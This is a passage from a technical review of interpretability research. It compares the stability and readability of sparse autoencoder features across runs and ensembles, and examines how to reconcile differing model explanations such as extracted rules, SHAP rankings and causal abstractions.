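For bagging, this result almost follows from how the ensemble is built. Every bagged feature comes unchanged from one ordinary SAE, and the test picks features at random, so the average score should be the same as for single SAEs, regardless of ensemble size. The small rise on Pythia-160M probably comes from the evaluation or the particular runs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, rescored one fixed SAE with different random seeds and found that two single scores must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful.

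The result is more informative for boosting, because its later SAEs train on the reconstruction error left by earlier ones, which might have had no describable pattern. The scores suggest that language models can describe the later SAEs' features about as well as those of an ordinary SAE.

Average scores can also hide large changes in the scores of individual features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text, the sampled passages, the describing model and the wording of the descriptions. Together these choices affected scores more than the type of SAE did. On three of the four measures, when new passages were drawn from the same text, the old and new lists of the ten best features had an overlap near or below chance.

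Even a reliable score would apply to one feature at a time. It measures whether someone who reads a description can tell where that feature is active, but not whether they can combine 7,600 active features into an account of what the language model is doing with a token. Eight near-copies of a clear feature each score as well as the original. The descriptions are cheap to write but hard to read together. At the price Paulo and colleagues give, $200 per million features, describing a dictionary of 129,000 would cost about $26.

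### Finding a concept and removing one

Users tend to look for the few active features that bear on a question and rarely read them all. A larger dictionary might help them find those few. Gadgil and colleagues tested two such uses.

The first is concept detection. For each concept, such as the topic of a news article or the language of a document, they found the feature whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the concept. They trained a simple classifier on that feature alone. In a further test, they used the best five features.

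The second is removing a spurious correlation. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies in which, for example, all the professors were men and all the nurses women, so it learned to rely on gender. They then zeroed the 20 features most closely linked to gender. The score is the fraction of the accuracy lost to the bias that zeroing these features restores. A negative score means the classifier got worse.

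The table averages each result over four datasets or four pairs of professions.

| Test | Language model | Base SAE | Large SAE | Eight bagged | Eight boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, best feature (accuracy) | Pythia-160M | 0.797 | 0.786 | 0.820 | 0.791 |
| Detection, best feature (accuracy) | Gemma 2-2B | 0.782 | 0.753 | 0.829 | 0.801 |
| Detection, best five (accuracy) | Pythia-70M | 0.835 | 0.834 | 0.788 | 0.839 |
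| Removing gender (share recovered) | Pythia-160M | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Removing gender (share recovered) | Gemma 2-2B | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Bagging was best at using a single feature to detect a concept. The gain probably comes more from having eight runs to choose from than from averaging, since the best feature across eight runs is likely to be better than the best from one. A user could find the same feature by searching the eight dictionaries separately, and it is as easy to interpret as any other.

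Bagging ranked first with one feature but last with five. On Pythia-70M, it scored 0.758 against the base SAE's 0.750 with one feature, and 0.788 against 0.835 with five. Gadgil and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the best five features may be near-copies of one another and add little new information.

The results for removing gender are harder to interpret. In the first version of the paper, which tested only Pythia-70M, bagging did worse than a single SAE on three of the four pairs of professions and no better on the fourth. Redundancy could again be the reason. Scale could also contribute, since each bagged feature has only an eighth of its original weight. Setting 20 of them to zero therefore removes about as much as removing two or three features from one SAE, and a fair comparison would remove 160. But the same reduced weight applies to Pythia-160M and Gemma, where bagging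 did better than the base SAE on average in the newer results.

Bagging did much worse on a related test, targeted probe perturbation, which sets the features for one class to zero and checks whether the model loses more information about that class than about others. On Pythia-160M, bagging scored 0.016 and the base SAE scored 0.264.

Neither of these removal tests deserves much weight. Chanin found that at some settings both scores fall as an SAE trains longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He concludes that researchers should not use either test to evaluate SAEs. In his audit, he found that testing how well a few features detect a concept was more reliable, especially with many datasets.

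### A higher stability score from more candidates

Gadgil and colleagues also report that ensembles are more stable. To measure this, they take each feature in one run, find the most similar feature in any of the other runs, and average these highest similarities:

stability = average over features of (highest cosine similarity with any feature in the other runs)

| Stability | Base SAE | Eight bagged | Eight boosted |
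|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.677 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.581 | 0.633 | 0.583 |

An ensemble has an advantage on this measure because the maximum is taken over more candidates. With five runs, each feature of the base SAE is compared with about 65,000 features from four other SAEs. Each bagged feature is compared with about 516,000 features from four other ensembles, which together contain 32 SAEs. Suppose one SAE in ten learns a certain feature. The chance that at least one other SAE has it is 34% among four SAEs and 97% among 32.

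For bagging, this probably accounts for the whole gain. The bagged features come from ordinary SAEs, so they are no more reproducible than the base SAE's features. Comparing a single SAE with 32 others should give the same score. Boosting had the same number of candidates but hardly gained, which suggests that its later features recur less often. Gadgil and colleagues think these features may be more specific.

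The number of candidates cannot explain the ensembles' advantage over the large SAE, because the large SAE has as many features as they do. However, Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share fewer features across seeds, so the large SAE is easy to beat on this measure. Duplicates may also raise bagging's score, because a feature that every run finds appears about eight times in a bagged dictionary, and each copy adds a high similarity to the average. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that duplicate features can inflate a similar measure of consistency, and gives scores recomputed without them.

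A stricter test would remove the duplicates first and then pair the remaining features one to one. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both Paulo and Belrose's one-to-one criterion and the average of the highest similarities, though for single SAEs. The same comparisons can help decide which features to keep. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses recurrence across runs to build a new dictionary instead of joining the old ones whole.

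## One dictionary built from features that recur across runs

Joining eight dictionaries keeps every feature from every run, including near-copies and features found in only one run. An analyst can instead keep only the features that recur across runs, up to the size of an ordinary dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same activations to find out which features recur, what the others do, and whether a dictionary of recurring features still reconstructs well.

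### How often a feature reappears

Each of the 96 is a TopK SAE with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token, trained on a billion tokens from one layer of the small language model GPT-2. All runs used the same data in the same order, so they differ only in their initial weights. For each feature in one SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues looked up the most similar feature in each of the other 95. They counted a match if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The feature's estimated reappearance probability is

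p̂ = X / N

where N is the number of other SAEs, here 95, and X is the number of them that contain a match. A feature with a match in 76 of the 95 has p̂ = 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.04. They call a feature *stable* if p̂ is at least 0.95, which takes 91 matches, and *unstable* if p̂ is at most 0.05, which allows four.

On average, two runs shared about 75% of their features. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% were shared on Llama 3 8B, using a stricter matching rule and a dictionary eight times as large.

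About 52% of the features were stable, 10% were unstable, and the other 38% fell between the two cut-offs. The paper describes this middle group as relatively few features, which slightly understates its size. For the overall average to be 0.75, the middle group's average must be about 0.6. Two analysts with one run each will often disagree about whether a feature in this group exists.

The share of unstable features also depends on the model and the layer. With dictionaries of the same size, 22% of features were unstable at GPT-2's layer 4 but only 3% at layer 10. In Gemma 2-2B, the share was at most about 4%. The highest share was 47%, in a dictionary of 65,536 features on Pythia-160M.

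### Stable features do most of the work

On average, unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%. Removing an unstable feature would therefore do less damage even if both kinds were equally useful when active. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues set N randomly chosen stable features to zero in one test and 4N unstable ones in the other, and repeated the draw ten times for each N.

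With N = 100, the first test removes about 0.44 active stable features per token (100 × 0.0044), and the second removes about 0.72 active unstable ones (400 × 0.0018). By count, the comparison therefore favours finding more harm from removing the unstable features. But removing them barely changed the explained variance, while removing far fewer stable features lowered it much more. The same happened to next-token prediction when the researchers put the damaged reconstructions back into GPT-2. Rare use therefore can't explain the difference, although coefficient size may explain part of it, since stable features more often have very large coefficients.

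Stable and unstable features also respond to different kinds of text. The researchers compared automated descriptions that predicted activations well. One unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tor" and another to words that begin with "Tro". Stable features include one for "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, and one for "no longer" and related negations. The word "substring" occurs in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. After seeing 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 sorted another 100 into the two groups with 88% accuracy, without being told what the groups were.

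A good description is still weak evidence that a feature will recur. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features were stable, yet many received high interpretability scores.

### The same plane, different axes

An unstable feature could be noise that one run happened to fit, or one of many equally good ways to describe something that every run finds. A plane illustrates the second case.

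Suppose that part of the activations varies only within a plane, and that each SAE covers it with three features. SAE coefficients cannot be negative, so two features would not reach every point. Run A's features point at 0°, 120° and 240°, and run B's at 60°, 180° and 300°. Every feature in one run is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other, which is a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match. Yet both runs can rebuild any point in the plane with at most two active features. The point (1, 0) is run A's first feature alone, while run B needs two:

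1 × (0.5, 0.866) + 1 × (0.5, −0.866) = (1, 0)

The individual directions fail to recur, but the space they span recurs exactly.

Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial version of this with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features in the plane had only about a 0.25 probability of reappearing, although the runs agreed on the plane itself much better than chance.

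In GPT-2 the shared region is far larger than a plane. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and the unstable features spread over about 450 to 500 of them, as measured by effective rank. An equal number of stable features spread over about 620. The main directions of the unstable features in one run approximated the unstable features of other runs well. Some overlap is expected by chance, because a random 480-dimensional subspace contains on average 62.5% of any vector's squared length. A classifier trained to pick out the unstable directions of one run also did almost as well on another run, which is harder to attribute to the size of the region.

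The size of the region also explains why a match can be so rare. If run B's three features were rotated at random, one would match a given feature of run A about 76% of the time. In hundreds of dimensions, two random directions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7.

This account may not cover every unstable feature. A shared region is enough to produce instability in the artificial model, but Gerasimov and colleagues say that instability in real models may also have other causes.

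### Naming a single feature

Naming a stable feature is fairly safe, because someone who trains another SAE will almost certainly find the same direction. The name of an unstable feature describes an axis that one run happened to learn. In the plane example, an analyst with run A could name three features, and an analyst with run B could name three others. Both lists would be correct, and both analysts could report the same plane, but neither list would show that the language model uses those three directions as units.

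For most tokens the damage is limited. Based on the frequencies above, a token's 64 active features include, on average, about 38 stable ones, three unstable ones and 23 in between. An analyst who browses the dictionary itself encounters unstable features more often, because they make up one in ten of its entries.

Evidence from Pythia-70M suggests that recurring features are true matches, rather than arbitrary members of a crowded region where some direction is always nearby. Arbitrary matches would often respond to different tokens, but Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90. The second-closest feature in the other run had a correlation of at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, where accidental matches should be most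 common.

The same study tests a way to predict which features recur without training many SAEs. A simple classifier used six statistics from a single run to separate features that recurred in both of two other runs from features that recurred in neither, with an AUC of 0.869. How often a feature is active, used alone, gave an AUC of only 0.610. The best single statistic was a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Features with closer neighbours recurred more, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. An analyst could attach the classifier's score to each feature's name, although the classifier must first be trained on a language model for which several SAE runs exist.

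Both studies probably overstate how well features recur. Every run used the data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think makes features easier to match.

### Building the pooled dictionary

The construction by Gerasimov and colleagues has four steps:

1. Go through the features of several source runs one by one, and add each to a pool unless its cosine similarity with a feature already there is 0.7 or more.
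2. Estimate the reappearance probability of each pooled feature from the source runs.
3. Keep the 16,384 most probable features, as many as one ordinary SAE has.
4. Use them to initialise a new SAE and train it briefly, on about two million tokens.

Suppose four runs find four features each. Two features occur in all four runs, one occurs in three, one occurs in two, and three occur in only one. Concatenation would list all 16. Merging duplicates leaves seven, and the final dictionary keeps the four that occurred in at least two runs.

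The last place in this example goes to a feature that half of the runs missed. The real construction also has to fill part of the dictionary with less certain features, because only about half of a run's features are stable. In one construction, the least recurrent features had a reappearance probability of about 0.3. A shorter dictionary would be more repeatable but would probably reconstruct less well.

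Few source runs are necessary. With only four, most selected features already had high reappearance probabilities, and the unstable share fell further as the researchers added runs. Four runs still require four times as much training as one. The final tuning adds only 0.2% of the tokens that one run uses.

After tuning, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one (about 0.89). A dictionary drawn at random from the pool also came close, so high explained variance does not require recurring features. A dictionary of the *least* recurrent features did worse than an SAE trained just as briefly from random weights.

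| Benchmark | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The pooled SAE did slightly better on the first two tests and slightly worse on the other two, which Chanin's audit found unreliable. The gain in interpretability is unsurprising because the method selects stable features, which were already easier to describe.

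The brief training also lowered the reappearance probability of some selected features, all of which had started well above zero. Apparently the SAE can reconstruct better by turning some features towards directions that other runs do not share. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as further evidence that less stable directions are useful and not mere noise. An analyst should therefore measure recurrence again after tuning.

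The pooled SAE has as many features as a single dictionary and as many active per token, so it is no harder to read, unlike the bagged and boosted ensembles of Gadgil and colleagues. However, it gives up their gain in fidelity, and the only benefit of using several runs is repeatability. A direct test of repeatability would be to build two dictionaries from separate sets of source runs and match them feature by feature. The published evidence is instead how often the selected features recur in ordinary runs.

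### Changing how one SAE trains

Pooling would be unnecessary if a single run gave a repeatable dictionary. The simplest way to get closer is to choose another type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same GPT-2 layer:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on coefficients | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
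| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (one learned threshold per feature) | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The older ReLU type has almost no unstable features. It explains nearly as much variance as the sparsest TopK SAE here, but uses almost three times as many active features. JumpReLU looks like the better compromise, since it matches the largest TopK SAE's explained variance with a third as many unstable features and only 13 more active features per token.

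*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricts feature directions by requiring each feature to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. To reduce computation, it averages 32,000 cluster centres of the data instead of all the activations. A relaxed version allows small departures from the average. On the image model DINOv2, the relaxed version had a stability (average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching) of 0.927, against 0.542 for a TopK SAE, while R² hardly changed (0.893 against 0.895).

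That is the largest gain of any single-run method here with so small a loss of fidelity, but some of it may come from a shared starting point. The published pseudocode uses the first cluster centres on the list as the initial dictionary, so runs that use the same centres begin with identical features, whatever the random seed. The method has also not carried over to text so far, as Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction when they tried it on language-model activations.

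Another approach penalises large weights. Jedryszek and Crook, in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added an L2 penalty (on the sum of squared weights) to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among features still in use, the share that three runs had in common rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also eliminated most features, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 in one setting. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with 1,500 features would learn much the same ones, but they did not train one to compare.

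Their baseline was also unusually poor. Without the penalty, under 10% of features had a match, even when only the directions had to agree. Lim and colleagues used a dictionary half the size on the same layer of the same model and found that 64% of features recurred in both other runs. The penalty may be correcting a problem that other training settings avoid.

### Training for longer

An SAE's reconstruction error settles long before its features do. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu tracked the training of SAEs on a tiny transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The error stopped falling by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The average similarity between each feature and its best match in another run kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73.

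Random dictionaries would score about 0.30 on this measure, because the best of many random matches is never zero. Early in training, the SAEs' features were no more alike than random ones. Liu also found that stopping early can be misleading, because a common technique that restarts inactive features raised the similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level of runs without the technique.

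Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same gap on Gemma 2-2B. They compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference, but 2% of features matched by Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion. With 50 million, reconstruction was very close to the reference and 29% of features matched.

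An analyst who stops training once reconstruction looks good may therefore stop much too soon. But more training doesn't remove all instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell early and then levelled off at about 8%. A single 10-billion-token run uses as many tokens as ten source runs for a pooled dictionary.

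### The same dictionary can give different explanations

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely measure the consistency of dictionaries, and report an average similarity of 0.80 for well-chosen TopK SAEs. But two SAEs with the same dictionary can activate different features for the same token.

Take the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (1.6, 0.8). Two sums rebuild it exactly, each with two active features:

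1.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (1.6, 0.8)

1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8)

One encoder may learn the first and another the second. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries this can happen however well the SAE reconstructs its input. They also prove that the lists nearly agree if reconstruction is good, the features that occur together are distinct enough, and the data are varied enough.

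Nelson and colleagues then measured the problem on Pythia-160M, with 40 active features per token. Two TopK SAEs had well-matched dictionaries, with an average similarity of 0.81, but the Jaccard index of their active features was only 0.40, or about 23 shared features out of 40. When they let coefficients be negative, so that one feature could also stand for its opposite, the index rose to 0.63, or about 31 out of 40. The reconstruction error rose slightly, from 0.166 to 0.177. On DINOv2, the same change barely raised the index, from 0.519 to 0.524. A more powerful encoder, combined with a penalty that keeps co-occurring features distinct, gave the lowest error on both models and the least agreement about which features were active.

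## Whether several disagreeing explanations give a reader one account

Averaging, matching and pooling do not always reduce the results of several runs to one explanation, so someone has to decide what to show the reader. Whether the remaining disagreement matters depends on what the reader wants the explanation for.

### Replacing a model or revealing its reasoning

After their experiments with G-REX, Johansson and colleagues argued that having several accurate, readable descriptions of the same relationship is an advantage. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) defends a similar view with a stricter definition. Each acceptable explanation must lie within distance θ of the true one and support a nearly optimal prediction model. By the triangle inequality, two acceptable explanations can then differ by at most 2θ.

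Zhou, Zhou and Hooker distinguish two uses of an extracted tree. A tree that replaces the model and makes the predictions itself can reasonably serve as the explanation for those predictions, even if chance partly determined its structure. But a tree meant to reveal something about the original model has to be reproducible, and they developed approximation trees for this use.

The two groups also want to describe different things. Johansson's group often used a neural network to find a relationship in the data, such as the one between advertising and memory, and a description of the data should be accurate. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker want to describe the model, which requires fidelity.

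### Two rules that fit equally well

Suppose an extractor may use only one condition to explain a model that decides on loans. Half of its runs return "approve if income is high", and the other half return "approve if savings are high". Income and savings usually go together, and the model might combine them in either of two ways:

| Applicants | Share | Income rule | Savings rule | Model that requires both | Model that requires either |
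|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, high savings | 45% | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| High income, low savings | 5% | Approve | Reject | Reject | Approve |
| Low income, high savings | 5% | Reject | Approve | Reject | Approve |
| Low income, low savings | 45% | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Each rule has a fidelity of 95%, however the model works. Johansson and colleagues are right that such scores give no reason to prefer one rule over another. If the bank discards the model and applies the income rule instead, that rule correctly explains every later decision, even though another run would have chosen savings.

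Both rules predict most of the model's decisions correctly, but either can mislead an applicant about what would change a decision. If the model requires both advantages, an applicant with neither who reads the income rule would expect a higher income to be enough, but the model would still reject her. If the model requires only one, an applicant with both who reads the same rule would expect to lose the loan after a pay cut, but the model would still approve her.

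Reproducibility alone does not solve this problem. An analyst could break the tie alphabetically, and every run would then return the income rule. If the income rule matched the model on slightly more applicants, a large enough query sample would have the same effect. In both cases, readers would still not learn that the model uses savings.

An analyst who sees both rules can test the target model on the applicants they disagree about, who are those with exactly one advantage. If the model rejects them all, it requires both advantages, and if it approves them all, one is enough. The analyst can then write one rule with two conditions that matches the model on every applicant. Here, having two explanations is useful mainly because they lead to a better single one, and a customer who receives only one of the two rules doesn't get that benefit.

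### Variation from the explainer and from retraining

Explanations can also differ because a company has retrained its model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the variation caused by retraining with the variation caused by randomness in the explanation method itself.

SHAP divides one prediction among the input variables. It reveals a person's values one variable at a time and fills in the others from a background sample of other people's records. Each variable's share is its average effect on the output over all possible orders of revealing the values. Computing this exactly is often too slow, so the software usually uses a small background sample.

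In the loan example, the background sample can change the ranking. For an applicant with both advantages and a model that requires both, income and savings each have an exact share of 0.275. If the background sample has 100 people, of whom six have only high savings and four have only a high income, income gets 0.02 more than savings. If the next sample reverses those two counts, savings ranks first. The shares hardly change, but someone who reads a ranked list gets a different main reason.

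Hwang and colleagues explained five kinds of models on four datasets. They varied the background sample five times with the trained model fixed, and separately varied the training seed with the explainer's settings fixed. The table's last column covers reruns of the explainer on a transformer for tabular data. It gives the share of comparisons in which the top three variables differed by more than a benchmark set by randomly perturbing a shared ranking.

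| Dataset | Records | Variables | Source that usually caused more variation | Top three differed beyond the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Retraining | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | Retraining | 28% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | Explainer | 49% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | Explainer | 24% |

Retraining probably matters more on small datasets because they constrain the model less. When Hwang and colleagues instead measured the straight-line distance between two lists of shares, the proportion above the corresponding benchmark rounded to zero everywhere. A stability score based on that distance would miss the changes in ranking.

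On Give Me Some Credit, even the leading variable differed between two runs for the same person and the same transformer in 42.9% of comparisons. A method that chooses a more representative background sample reduced this to 32.0%. Explanations were also unstable for some confident predictions.

Replacing the background records with a few cluster centres made the runs much more similar, but it also changed the result. On Give Me Some Credit, in 78% to 90% of comparisons, the top three variables differed from those computed with the full background by more than the benchmark. For a decision tree, this happened in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with ordinary random samples.

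Averaging is a better remedy for variation from the background sample. When a dataset has at most ten variables, as three of these do, the software's budget of 1,024 combinations covers every subset of variables. The average of five runs with 100 background records each should then equal the result of one run with all 500. The reader still gets one list of the same length, and in the loan example the shares of income and savings would become closer to equal.

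Averaging SHAP explanations across retrained models explains a committee that averages the models' outputs, because SHAP shares are linear in a model's output. This is useful if the company uses such a committee. If a single model rejected the applicant, another model's explanation may be correct but irrelevant to her case.

Retrained models can rely on different variables even when they make the same prediction. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks, varying one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights, the order of the data or the random dropping of units. They compared explanations between networks of similar accuracy that gave an input the same label. On tabular data, varying the initial weights generally led to the least agreement about the most important variables.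 On images, the effects of the three sources differed less.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, conclude that even a faithful explanation made after training can be arbitrary, because it depends on which model training happened to produce. They build a fixed library of more than 33,000 concepts into the language model, so each output score is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. With a fixed library, the explanations of two models can be compared concept by concept, whereas sparse autoencoder features must be matched first. However, two models could still assign different contributions to the same concept.

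### What an average leaves out

The average of several explanations may not match any of them. In the earlier example of a model with three output levels, half of the two-leaf trees split at 1/3 and the other half at 2/3. Averaging the thresholds gives 1/2, which none of the trees uses. This threshold lies in the middle of a range where the target model's output is constant. The best tree that splits there has an error of 0.0556, a third higher than the error of either original tree.

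Averaging outputs can also produce a kind of result that none of the original explanations gives. In the loan example, with approval as 1 and rejection as 0, averaging the two rules gives applicants half a point for each advantage, so those with exactly one get 0.5. This lowers the mean squared error from 0.05 to 0.025, but a reader would see a graded score, although both rules and the target model return only yes or no.

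One could also average only some of the explanations. Averaging the SHAP shares of all the trees in a random forest gives the SHAP shares of the forest. In *Combination of Weak Learners eXplanations to Improve Random Forest eXplicability Robustness*, Pala and García-Cuesta (2024) propose AXOM, which averages the shares of only the trees that voted with the majority. They argue that the other trees add noise.

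They measured how much an explanation changes, relative to the change in the input, when each variable moves by up to 1% of its range. Lower values mean that similar inputs get more similar explanations.

| Dataset | Single tree | Forest | AXOM | Trees that AXOM ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 12.1% |
| Glass | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.27 | 24.9% |
| Seeds | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 14.0% |
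| Banknote | 1.75 | 1.58 | 1.28 | 2.5% |

AXOM improved on the forest's ordinary explanation in all four comparisons, and the differences were statistically significant, although three of the test sets had only 18 to 22 cases. But the measure does not test fidelity. On the wine data, the single tree had a perfect score because none of the small changes moved an input to another branch, yet it classified only 88.9% of test cases correctly, while the forest classified all of them correctly.

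AXOM can also make a close decision look unanimous. Suppose six of ten trees approve a loan and four reject it. Suppose also that the whole forest and the six approving trees each have an average output of 0.5 across all applicants. SHAP shares add up to the output minus its average, so the forest's shares total 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The six approving trees all return 1, so AXOM's shares total 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The explanation leaves out the reasons for the four rejections, which made the vote close. AXOM therefore explains the majority's votes better than it explains the forest as a whole.

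Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, tested when combining explanations helps. They applied ten explanation methods to image classifiers, had each method rank the patches of an image, and combined the rankings by simple averaging or one of four voting rules. The theory behind these rules assumes that each ranking π is a noisy copy of one true ranking π*:

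probability of π ∝ exp(−γ × distance between π and π*)

Here γ determines how quickly larger errors become rarer. The true ranking is unknown, so Xu and colleagues used the combined ranking in its place. They kept only a subset of explanations whose distances fitted this pattern. The table gives classification performance after masking the 20 highest-ranked patches. Lower is better, because masking the patches the network relies on should reduce performance most.

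| Combination | ImageNet, all ten | ImageNet, filtered | Skin images, all ten | Skin images, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single explanation | 0.34 | – | 0.52 | – |
| Simple averaging | 0.37 | – | 0.57 | – |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Schulze method | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Kemeny–Young method | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

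Simple averaging did worse than the best single explanation on both datasets, while every filtered vote did better. But on a related measure based on changes in the predicted label, where lower is again better, the best single explanation beat the filtered votes on ImageNet, scoring 0.34 against their 0.37 to 0.43. Filtering may also help by removing poor explanations, so the gain over the unfiltered votes may not come entirely from a better fit with the theory.

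Reruns of one method seem more likely to share a central ranking, with errors scattered around it, than ten different methods, which measure importance in different ways. But the loan extractor's runs would not share one, even though they differ only by chance, because half rank income first and half rank savings first.

### The common core, a typical member and the full set

An analyst has several alternatives to averaging. The table applies them to the two loan rules, in the case where the target model requires both advantages.

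| What the reader gets | In the loan example | How well it matches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Half a point for each advantage | Squared error of 0.025, against 0.05 for each rule |
| Common core | Approve if both are high, reject if both are low, otherwise no answer | Correct for the 90% of applicants it covers |
| Typical member | One of the two rules | Correct for 95% |
| Full set | Both rules, each found in half of the runs | Correct for 95% each |
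| Different rules for different inputs | Income rule if savings are high, savings rule if they are low | Correct for everyone |

The common core is safest when it covers most inputs. Here it is the set of decisions on which the rules agree. The rules share no conditions, because one uses only income and the other only savings. A core built from shared conditions tends to leave out variables that can substitute for each other, even if the model always depends on one of them.

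A typical member is the explanation with the smallest total distance from the others. Unlike an average, it is a rule or tree that the extractor produced, so it keeps its readable form. It works well if the runs cluster around one explanation. If they form two equal groups, the choice between them is arbitrary, and the reader doesn't learn that the other group exists. The analyst could show one example from each group, with that group's share of the runs.

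Showing the full set of explanations leaves nothing out, and two rules are easy to read. With hundreds of runs, the reader needs a summary, such as how often each variable appears or how closely the formulas agree on its rank. Separate frequencies can hide how the variables relate. For example, "income in 50% of runs, savings in 50%" could describe an extractor that uses exactly one of the two variables in every run, or one that uses both in half of the runs and neither in the other half.

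### A different explanation for different inputs

Explanations that disagree may each be right about a different part of the model's behaviour. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this idea to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model they had trained for the task, adds three numbers from 1 to 10. The network might add the first two numbers first, the last two first, or all three at once. A small causal model describes the intermediate steps in each case.

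They tested each description by swapping values inside the network. Suppose the network is computing 2 + 3 + 4, and the researchers replace the value in the part that supposedly holds the first subtotal with that part's value from 5 + 1 + 7. If the description is right, the network should now output 6 + 4 = 10. Faithfulness is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output.

In the middle layers, every informative description was only partly faithful, so Pîslar and colleagues assigned different inputs to different descriptions. Their algorithm looks for the largest group of inputs on which one description reaches a chosen level of faithfulness, removes that group and repeats the search. The remaining inputs go to a trivial model, which specifies no intermediate steps. The strength of the combined explanation is the share of inputs that receive an informative description.

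The gains were clearest on a second task with 64 logical expressions. When Pîslar and colleagues required perfect faithfulness, no single description covered more than half of the expressions, but one pair covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80% faithfulness, each single description covered every expression, so combining them added nothing.

This approach gives the reader one account per input and shows which inputs remain unexplained. But the reader must also know which account applies. In the loan example, that depends on savings, and stating the condition gives the complete rule that both advantages are necessary. The algorithm instead selects inputs by how well the swaps work, so the groups may not follow any simple rule. Both tasks were small enough to test every input. A larger task would need a readable rule for assigning new inputs, which would make the explanation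 longer.

### What people do with several explanations

Research on single explanations suggests that form matters as well as length. In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues had people solve classification problems with decision tables, decision trees and two kinds of rules. Tables did best on accuracy, speed and confidence. In 2019, Lage and colleagues ran controlled experiments with sets of if-then rules in two domains and three kinds of tasks. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, summarise the result as showing that cognitive complexity predicts performance better than size alone. The number of rules in an ensemble is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is to read, since ten rules that reuse familiar conditions may be easier than five that each introduce a new one.

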